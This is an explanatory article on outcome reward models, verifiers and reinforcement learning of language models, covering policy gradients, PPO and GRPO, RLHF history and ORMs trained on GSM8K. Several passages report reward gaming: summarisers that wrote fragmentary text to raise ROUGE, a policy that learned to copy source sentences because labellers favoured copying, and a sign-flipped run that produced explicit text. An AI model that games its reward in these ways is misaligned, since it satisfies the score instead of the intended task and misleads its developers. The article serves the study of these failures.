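# Outcome-based reward models and verifiers in the reinforcement learning of language models

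## How a language model is trained on rewards

An outcome reward is a number that scores a language model's finished response, with no separate marks for the steps that led to it. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and shifts towards whatever scored well. For a mathematics problem, the score might be 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. For a poem, which has no answer key, the score might come from a second neural network trained to predict which poems people prefer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checking, that most open reasoning models are now trained using scores from programmatic checks. Scores from trained networks came into wide use earlier and remain common. When a developer could use either, the choice depends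 largely on how each kind of score goes wrong once a model trains against it.

### Many choices, one score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a sampling procedure draws one, and the drawn token joins the text before the next step begins. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

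π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) treats each next word as an action and gives the reward only when the sequence ends. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), practitioners often treat the entire response as a single action. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the response does not affect the next prompt, and early tokens count as much as late ones. A 500-token solution therefore involves 500 choices but receives a single reward, which does not show which choices deserved it.

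In ordinary language-model training, the text supplies the correct next token at every position, and calculus shows how to adjust each parameter to make that token slightly more probable. A score on a finished text supplies no correct next token, and the developer can't simply differentiate it, that is, calculate how much it would change if a parameter moved slightly. Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train on BLEU, a translation metric that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. If a parameter change raises a word's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, the sampled sentence usually stays the same, and so does the count. Occasionally a different word is sampled and the count jumps. Scores from an answer key behave the same way, because a sampled answer changes from "41" to "42" in one step. Even a neural network that returns smooth scores has this problem, because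 the tokens it reads are sampled discretely.

The *average* score does change smoothly. If a model solves a problem 25 per cent of the time, a small change to its parameters can raise that to 26 per cent. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to increase this average.

### The objective

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from the expected reward: draw a prompt from the dataset, draw a response from the policy, score it, and average over many such draws. They did not maximise that quantity alone. They gave each response the modified reward

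R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

where r is the original score, ρ is the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β is a constant that the developer picks. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The objective is then the expected reward minus β times this divergence, and the subtracted part is the KL penalty.

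Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23. If the response has become about 22,000 times as probable, the penalty reaches 1 and cancels the whole reward for a correct answer.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output. It also stops the policy from producing kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless, which is very important when the reward is learned. In their experiments on style, the penalty also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges, letting the policy move further from its starting point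 raised the reward but made the text less natural.

Lambert reports that many developers who moved from training on human preferences to training on checkable answers have since stopped using the penalty entirely, presumably because they trust an answer key on unfamiliar text more than they would trust a trained network.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

To raise the average score, the developer needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. Write the average for one prompt as a sum over all possible responses, each contributing π(y | x) · r(y). Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(y | x) · r(y). A standard identity, ∇π = π · ∇log π, turns this back into an average over the policy's own responses:

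gradient = average of r(y) · ∇log π(y | x)

The score now appears only as a multiplier, so the developer does not have to differentiate it. The developer samples some responses, scores them, computes the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make each response more probable, and multiplies that direction by the response's score. This is the policy-gradient estimate, and its simplest version is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Because the estimate works with any scoring rule, developers can use the same training procedure with preference models, answer keys and test suites.

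The estimate is noisy because it rests on a handful of samples from a vast set of possible texts. Lambert notes that the noise is worse where rewards are sparse and most samples score 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, an estimate of how well the policy generally does on the prompt. The multiplier becomes r − b, which practitioners call the advantage. Ranzato and colleagues interpret the rule as encouraging choices that led to a reward above the baseline and discouraging those that led to a reward below it. If the policy solves a prompt nine times in ten, then without a baseline each correct response gets a multiplier of 1 and each failure gets 0. With b = 0.9, a correct response gets 0.1 and a failure gets −0.9, so each rare failure is weighted more heavily than each success.

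Subtracting b does not bias the estimate as long as b does not depend on the response being scored. Probabilities sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's responses, and so does b times ∇log π.

A baseline doesn't help if the policy never produces a good response. With vocabularies of roughly ten thousand words, Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge in reasonable time from a randomly initialised model, so they first trained the model to predict the next word and then introduced the reward gradually. Developers today start from a pretrained language model for much the same reason.

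### PPO and GRPO

Sampling responses from a large model takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes clipping this ratio to a narrow interval around 1, which removes the incentive to move it any further. If the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, there is no incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20%. PPO also trains an additional network, the value function, which provides a baseline by predicting the eventual reward from each unfinished response.

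That additional network is often about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well when only the last token of a response carries a score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The developer samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

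Every token in the response receives this advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the training loss.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem, and two of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The two upward pushes and the six downward ones add up to zero. Other splits of the same eight responses give quite different numbers:

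| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

The advantage is large for a lone success on a hard problem and strongly negative for a lone failure on an easy one. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero) and the reward contributes no gradient. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the scoring is perfect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out these groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the worked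 example. According to Lambert, the division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, but removing it also weakens the signal from problems that the policy has only just begun to solve.

The calculation does not check whether the rewards are accurate, so if one of the two responses scored as correct were actually wrong, it would still get 1.73.

### Expert iteration and best-of-n

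Developers can also use scores to improve a model's answers without a policy gradient. In expert iteration, the developer samples many responses, fine-tunes the model on the high-scoring ones as ordinary training text, and may repeat the cycle with the improved model. Lambert calls the sample-select-train procedure rejection sampling, and reports that successful uses have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

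The rule for selecting responses affects which prompts are represented in the training data. One rule keeps the best response to each prompt. Another keeps the highest-scoring responses in the whole pool. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, this second rule takes two responses from one prompt and none from another. He also suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on randomly chosen responses as a control. If the copy trained on selected responses does no better, the score or the pool of samples did not provide a useful signal.

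When rewards are 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, expert iteration is closely related to the policy gradient. Taking one small training step on all the correct responses moves the model in the same direction as a policy gradient step without a baseline. The main difference from a policy gradient with a baseline is that expert iteration discards incorrect responses instead of making them less likely.

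Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time and the scores are always accurate, the probability that best-of-8 succeeds is the probability that at least one of eight independent attempts is right, which is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent. The score has to be available when someone uses the model, but a user with a new mathematics problem has no answer key. Best-of-n in deployment therefore usually needs a score that works without a reference answer, although a programmer with a test suite is an exception.

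### Where the score comes from

A reward model is a trained network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, without using a reference answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on human choices among four candidate texts, which makes it a preference reward model. Reinforcement learning against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An outcome reward model (ORM) has the same form but learns from labels that record whether a solution reached the correct final answer or passed its tests. Process reward models learn from labels on individual steps. All of these models need labels only during their own training, and can afterwards score responses to prompts that nobody has answered.

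A checker is an ordinary program. Gupta and Joshi distinguish programs that extract the final answer, standardize its format and compare it with a reference from programs that execute the response, for instance by running code against unit tests or passing a formal proof to the proof system Lean. A checker needs no training data, but it does need an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement for every prompt, which limits the questions a developer can train on. It can also be too literal. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, although they are equal.

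A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether a response agrees with the reference answer. It depends on the reference, as a checker does, but it can handle an answer in unexpected notation or plain words. Like a reward model, it is a neural network with learned weaknesses. Training on scores from checkers or model-based verifiers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

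Papers from 2021 and 2022 used "verifier" for a trained network that estimates whether a solution is correct without access to the answer. This is an outcome reward model in the terms above, so a 2021 paper that reports gains from "training verifiers" is evidence about reward models. Later authors, including Gupta and Joshi, mostly use the word for a procedure that tests a response against a reference answer, a test suite or a proof system. Here, "verifier" without qualification has this later meaning.

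## Early rewards for whole texts, from overlap scores to human comparisons

When Ranzato and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to text in 2015, the usual training method differed from actual use in two ways. During training, a model predicted each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it had to continue from its own words, so one mistake could lead to more. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Training also graded one word at a time, while researchers judged the finished system by a score for the whole text. Reinforcement learning could address both problems, because the model trains on text it wrote itself and the reward can be the same score that researchers report.

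### Training on overlap scores

MIXER, the algorithm Ranzato and colleagues used to introduce the reward gradually, at first applies REINFORCE only to the last two or three words of each sequence and trains the rest in the ordinary way. It then extends REINFORCE backwards in stages until it covers the whole sequence. The reward was BLEU for translation and image captions. For headlines it was ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on captions, and ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on headlines.

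These gains are on the metrics used as rewards, and such gains may not carry over to other metrics. The headline-generation model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained without reinforcement learning, while a model trained on BLEU scored 9.32. One likely reason is that ROUGE-2, as used here, measures only how much of the reference text the output covers, so it does not penalise surplus words as BLEU does.

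Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, tried the idea on a far larger system and also asked people about the results. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU. It counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output and the reference share, then divides by the total number of such sequences in whichever text has more. If the reference is "the cat sat down" and the output is "the cat sat", all six sequences in the output match, but the reference contains ten, so the score is 0.6.

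Refinement with this reward raised BLEU on English–French from 38.95 to 39.92 but lowered it slightly on English–German, from 24.67 to 24.60. On the English–French development set, reinforcement learning added about 1.7 points with a plain search for the most probable translation, but only 0.8 after the researchers tuned two search settings that correct for length and omitted content. Tuning these simpler settings therefore provided some of the same improvement.

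For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues combined eight models into one system. Reinforcement learning raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the system averaged 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after, compared with 4.82 for human translations. The sample was small and the BLEU gain modest, so the raters' scores might not have revealed a slight improvement. The researchers also considered that BLEU might not match what raters perceive, and they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

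With summaries the raters saw a clear difference, and it was for the worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the reward, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed. Their baseline was the summary that the model produced when it always took the most probable word, so a sampled summary became more likely only if it beat the model's default output. Five people rated each summary for 100 news articles on scales from 1 to 10:

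| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries. In one example about a Formula 1 race, its summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the model trained only on next-word prediction. Yet the summary trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The metric counts only words shared with the reference, and these fragments contain some of them. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

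Mixing in next-word prediction made the summaries readable again by keeping the model close to ordinary prose, much as a KL penalty would, but it did not make them accurate. For the same article, the combined model's summary described the driver Jenson Button as "his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense, and still scored 44.00. The later *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) says that ROUGE's defects probably grow when the same score serves as both reward and evaluation. Its human raters found summaries more relevant when the reward included a learned metric.

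### Whether the reward mattered at all

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) made a different criticism. Training a German–English translation model with a BLEU-based reward raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, but repeating the run with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, raised it almost as much, to 30.72.

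A constant reward carries no information about quality, and its average update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline adds no bias. But each individual update makes the sampled word more probable. A pretrained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words, so the sampled word is usually one that was already probable, and a typical update sharpens the distribution. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it accounted for much of the gain, since a sharper distribution can raise BLEU by itself.

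Their simulations also suggested that the reward would have trouble doing more. They took realistic starting probabilities over a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and gave the best token a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens a reward of 1 and all others 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. In their real translation model, when the most probable token was wrong, the correct one ranked fourth or lower about half the time. A policy rarely samples such tokens, so their high reward rarely affects training.

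Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that this result depended on the setting, because a model already trained on the same kind of text has little left to learn from a reward. In that setting they found the same weak effects, with gains of about half a BLEU point. They then took a model pretrained on a different collection of translations and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to subtitles of talks, which left much more room for improvement. A constant reward left the score at its starting value of 20.35. A BLEU reward raised it to 22.62, and subtracting a running average of past rewards raised it to 24.53. A method that compares five sampled translations of the same sentence reached 27.08, still below the 29.38 reached by ordinary training on the reference translations.

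The constant-reward run also sharpened the model's distribution more than any other reinforcement learning run but produced no gain, so sharpening is a poor explanation of the other gains. Both papers are compatible with the view that reinforcement learning can follow the reward, but that a small gain may have little to do with the reward when the pretrained model is already strong on the task. Distinguishing the two cases requires a control run with an uninformative reward. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, also reports that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on stronger baselines.

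### Learning a reward from comparisons

Overlap scores need a reference text for every prompt and measure only resemblance to it. Researchers in games and robotics had a harder version of this problem, since nobody can write a formula for a good backflip, though a person can recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward. Asking a person about every attempt would have been far too expensive, because the systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

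The labellers watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The researchers asked for choices rather than marks out of ten because people's choices were much more consistent.

To turn choices into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose that the reward model gives item A the score r(A) and item B the score r(B). The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

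P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

A clip's score, r, is the sum of the predicted rewards over its moments. The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. The higher-scoring clip's chance is 73 per cent with a gap of 1, 88 per cent with a gap of 2 and 95 per cent with a gap of 3. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

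Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen item preferred to rejected item)

With a gap of 1 in favour of the chosen item, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other item, the loss would be −log 0.27, or about 1.31. A more surprising choice also produces a stronger correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is P − 1, so its magnitude is 0.27 for the expected choice, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the unexpected one, which narrows it. Once the model predicts a choice with near certainty, that comparison barely changes the scores.

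People also make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This caps the predicted preference at 95 per cent and limits how far a single mistaken click can shift the scores.

They tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The system learned on most of the games but failed to pass the first level of Qbert, where short clips are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, apparently because labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips,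 a behaviour with no existing score, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Each result with human labels came from a single run, so the tasks can only be compared roughly.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, a reward model trained only on early clips sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, so people had to keep comparing new clips throughout training.

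### Human preferences for text

Ziegler and colleagues brought this method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Because their labellers picked the best of four texts, the loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

loss = −log [ exp r(x, y_chosen) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ]

Here x is the prompt and the sum runs over all four texts. If the chosen text scores 1 and the others 0, the predicted probability of that choice is e / (e + 3), or about 48 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. With two texts, the loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns one number for the text, so its initial weights already encoded some knowledge of English.

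The style tasks needed little data. After 5,000 labelled choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original model 88 per cent of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description. Collecting 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Labellers also preferred the policy trained on human choices 77 per cent of the time over one trained on the output of a classifier that recognises positive product reviews. The classifier's measure of positive sentiment evidently did not transfer well from product reviews to story excerpts.

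Training a model to summarise took 60,000 human choices, and the results were much harder to interpret. The texts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and posts from Reddit. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to those of a model trained in the ordinary way on reference summaries in 80% of comparisons on the news articles and 97% on the Reddit posts. They even preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references, in 84% and 96% of comparisons. But its ROUGE score on the news articles, averaged over three variants, was 28.7, lower than the 31.1 of the model trained on reference summaries.

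### Copied summaries and a reversed sign

The model had mostly learned to copy. Ziegler and colleagues found that it took whole sentences from the source 98 per cent of the time on news articles and 71 per cent on Reddit posts. It chose which sentences to copy, for example by skipping greetings at the start of a post, but the labellers slightly preferred a trivial method that returned the first three sentences of the source.

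Rewarding copying can reasonably be defended as consistent with the instructions. Labellers had to penalise inaccuracy, the instructions did not mention copying, and a sentence copied from an article usually remains true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they judged 29 of the trained model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for the ordinary model.

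Labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary 89 per cent of the time, which accuracy does not easily explain. The researchers concluded that many labellers were probably checking for copied text, because that is much faster than checking facts. The reward model learned to favour copying along with the intended goal, and the policy then learned to copy. Human evaluation couldn't reveal this, since the evaluators came from the same pool as the labellers and followed the same instructions. The researchers called such an evaluation perilous. It can show that the policy fits the labellers' choices, but not that those choices capture what the developer wanted.

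The labels were also noisy. On four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, and with the hired labellers 46 per cent of the time on Reddit summaries and 38 per cent on sentiment. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because four samples from one model can be about equally good. But the reward model was still learning from labels that only roughly reflected the researchers' own standard.

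Another failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward in one run, so the policy trained towards whatever the reward model rated worst. The same error also affected the KL penalty, and the net effect was that training still held the policy close to natural language. Because the instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the policy soon produced fluent text of that kind. Ziegler and colleagues noticed only after the run had finished.

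### From summaries to instructions

Ziegler and colleagues found that continuous labelling made quality control difficult, because they often discovered problems with a labeller only after the reward model had trained on the bad data. They recommended working in batches: collecting choices, training the reward model, freezing it while training the policy against it, and then collecting new choices on the improved policy's output.

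Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, adopted this approach in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). Their labellers compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, with detailed instructions and regular feedback from the researchers. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train a policy that had first learned from reference summaries. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references, and this time the model was not simply copying. Quality fell when the researchers optimised a policy too far against the reward model.

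*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from a single task to general requests. To build InstructGPT, they first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labellers. Labellers then ranked several responses to the same prompt, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of four responses contains six pairs. After reinforcement learning, labellers preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was many times larger. The requests included brainstorming, rewriting and open questions, for which an overlap score would have been nearly useless.

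### What a preference score measures

A preference reward model for text already supplies an outcome reward, because it scores only the finished response and its labels do not record which sentence led people to prefer that response. In the robotics experiments, people also judged only whole clips, but the network predicted a reward for each moment.

The score from a reward model trained on human comparisons does not show whether a response is correct. Suppose someone asks a language model for 7 × 8, and it answers 54 in one response and 63 in another. A labeller who has to choose may prefer 54 because it is closer, or 63 because the explanation is clearer. Either choice enters the training data as a win, and the loss treats it the same as a win for the correct answer, 56. If the language model later samples only wrong answers, best-of-n still returns the one with the highest score.

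The scale has no fixed zero either. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. This is harmless in reinforcement learning, because subtracting a baseline for the prompt removes the extra 10. But without a fixed zero, no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 3 on one problem need not indicate a better answer than a score of 1 on another.

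Preferences can still reflect correctness if labellers check the answers and choose accordingly. How well they do so depends on what the labellers can and will check, and in the summarisation experiments many seem to have just looked for copied sentences. A long mathematical solution is harder to check than a news summary, but a developer can compare its final answer with a key and label the solution right or wrong without asking for anyone's preference.

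## Training a reward model on right and wrong final answers

With an answer key, researchers can label hundreds of thousands of final answers as right or wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used one to train a reward model for school arithmetic. GPT-3 models wrote plausible solutions but often made a mistake partway through and rarely recovered from it. Extrapolating from ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 per cent of their problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They instead sampled many solutions and trained a second network to pick one.

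The problems came from GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 word problems released with the paper, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Hired workers wrote the problems and explained each solution in ordinary sentences. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and every final answer is a whole number, which makes it easy to compare with the answer key.

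### From an answer key to training data

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, which they called the generator, on the human-written solutions for two epochs, or passes through the training set. They stopped this early because the share of problems that the generator solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, even though its accuracy with a single attempt kept rising more or less steadily over 100 epochs. Repeated exposure to the same solutions made the model overconfident, so its 100 attempts covered fewer and fewer approaches.

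When training a reward model, variety in the generator's solutions matters more than the generator's single-attempt accuracy. If the generator writes nearly the same solution to a problem 100 times, the labels are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0, and the reward model gets little contrast between good and bad solutions to that problem. A reward model also can't select a correct solution that the generator never writes.

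They then sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. This produced 750,000 labelled solutions without any new human judgements. The generator wrote out its reasoning each time, which greatly improved its accuracy. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems when it wrote full solutions, compared with 5.2 per cent when it was fine-tuned to state only the final answer.

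Finally, they trained a separate network, which they called a verifier, on the labelled solutions for one epoch. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) introduced the name outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM, for such a network in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. On a new problem, the system generates 100 solutions and selects the one with the highest ORM score, a method called best-of-100.

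### Reading a score from a language model

The ORM starts as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. At each position, a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts these numbers into probabilities. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for scoring. They multiplied its logit by one learned constant and added another:

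vₜ = gain × (logit of the reserved token at position t) + bias

The scoring part therefore adds only two parameters, and the other logits remain available for predicting the next word. Let z be the solution's label, 1 or 0. The scoring loss adds up the squared errors over the tokens of the solution, leaving out the question:

loss = Σₜ (vₜ − z)²

Every token has the same target. In a solution that ends in a wrong answer, even a flawless first sentence has the target 0.

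Cobbe and colleagues added the ordinary next-word loss on the human-written solutions to the scoring loss, with equal weight. To balance the two kinds of data, they repeated each human solution 100 times. The combined loss worked better than the scoring loss alone, presumably because a network that predicts the language of solutions well has more information to use when it scores them.

Lambert reports in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, that the next-word loss did not remain the default. The version he treats as standard also replaces squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no label. Cobbe and colleagues had tried cross-entropy and found that it made almost no difference.

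### What a score on an unfinished solution means

Copying the final label onto early tokens looks crude, since nobody could know from the first sentence how a solution will end. But it has a precise consequence. Take an unfinished solution s, and suppose that a fraction p of the generator's continuations from s reach the right answer. If the network outputs v at this point, its average squared error is

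p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on v, so the error is smallest when v = p. The best score at s is therefore the probability that this particular generator, continuing from s, ends with the right answer. Cross-entropy is also smallest at v = p, which fits the finding that the choice of loss made little difference. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove the result for squared error in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* by showing that the best score for a prefix is the average label of the sampled solutions that share it.

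Suppose eight sampled solutions to the cookie problem all begin "Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies". Six convert 8 dozen to 96, divide by 16 and answer 6. The other two skip the conversion, divide 8 by 16 and answer 0.5. The targets after the first sentence are therefore six 1s and two 0s. A score of 1 gives a total squared error of 2, and so does a score of 0.5. A score of 0.75 gives the lowest possible error, 6 × 0.0625 + 2 × 0.5625 = 1.5.

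The opening sentence contains no mistake, but its score is below 1 because this generator sometimes leaves out the conversion later. The same sentence should score 1 with a stronger generator that always included the conversion, and 0.25 with a weaker one that left it out six times in eight. Once the solution is complete, the score should in principle no longer depend on the generator, because the answer is either right or wrong.

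In practice, long prefixes rarely recur word for word among 100 samples, so the network has to generalise from similar prefixes. Its scores therefore depend on which solutions the generator produced and which of them the network treats as similar.

An ORM can therefore go out of date when a developer trains the generator further. One remedy is to keep training the scoring model on the policy's new programs and their test results, as in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023). The need for this varies. Uesato and colleagues retrained their ORM in every round of some runs, but in preliminary trials a fixed ORM did about as well when the generator had first learned from human-written solutions.

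Lambert distinguishes ORMs from the value functions used in PPO because an ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while a value function learns from the current policy's samples. Cobbe and colleagues, however, describe their token-by-token scorer as a value function. This description is justified because an ORM and a value function have the same target if the labelled solutions come from the current policy and the only reward is 1 for a right answer.

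Developers can also use scores on unfinished solutions to choose how a solution continues. Yu and colleagues sampled several candidates for the next step, kept those with the highest scores and repeated the process from each. They tested this on the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, so a bad first move can make success impossible. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time with 20 candidates at each step, compared with 11 per cent when it always took the most probable continuation and 11.7 per cent when it took the most common result of 100 full attempts. The advantage may be smaller on word problems. Yu and colleagues report that step-by-step selection often did better than ranking complete solutions on GSM8K, but Uesato and colleagues found in early experiments that it raised the error rate by one or two percentage points.

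### How well the ranking worked

Trained on the full GSM8K training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with an ORM of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, if computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the smaller models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the larger model.

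The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the ORM from that of having 100 attempts, because the most common answer among the 100 might be a good choice without any reward model. Another experiment suggests that the ranking did help. Cobbe and colleagues let the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer, and with 100 samples the results were best when only the top three to five voted.

When the training set was small, ranking with the ORM did no better than fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues think that the network memorised the answers to the training problems before it learned how to recognise good reasoning in general. Each problem appears with 100 different solutions, so a network that has learned that the answer to the cookie problem is 6 can label all 100 of its solutions without using the reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter ORMs overtook fine-tuning with fewer training problems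 than the 6-billion-parameter ones did.

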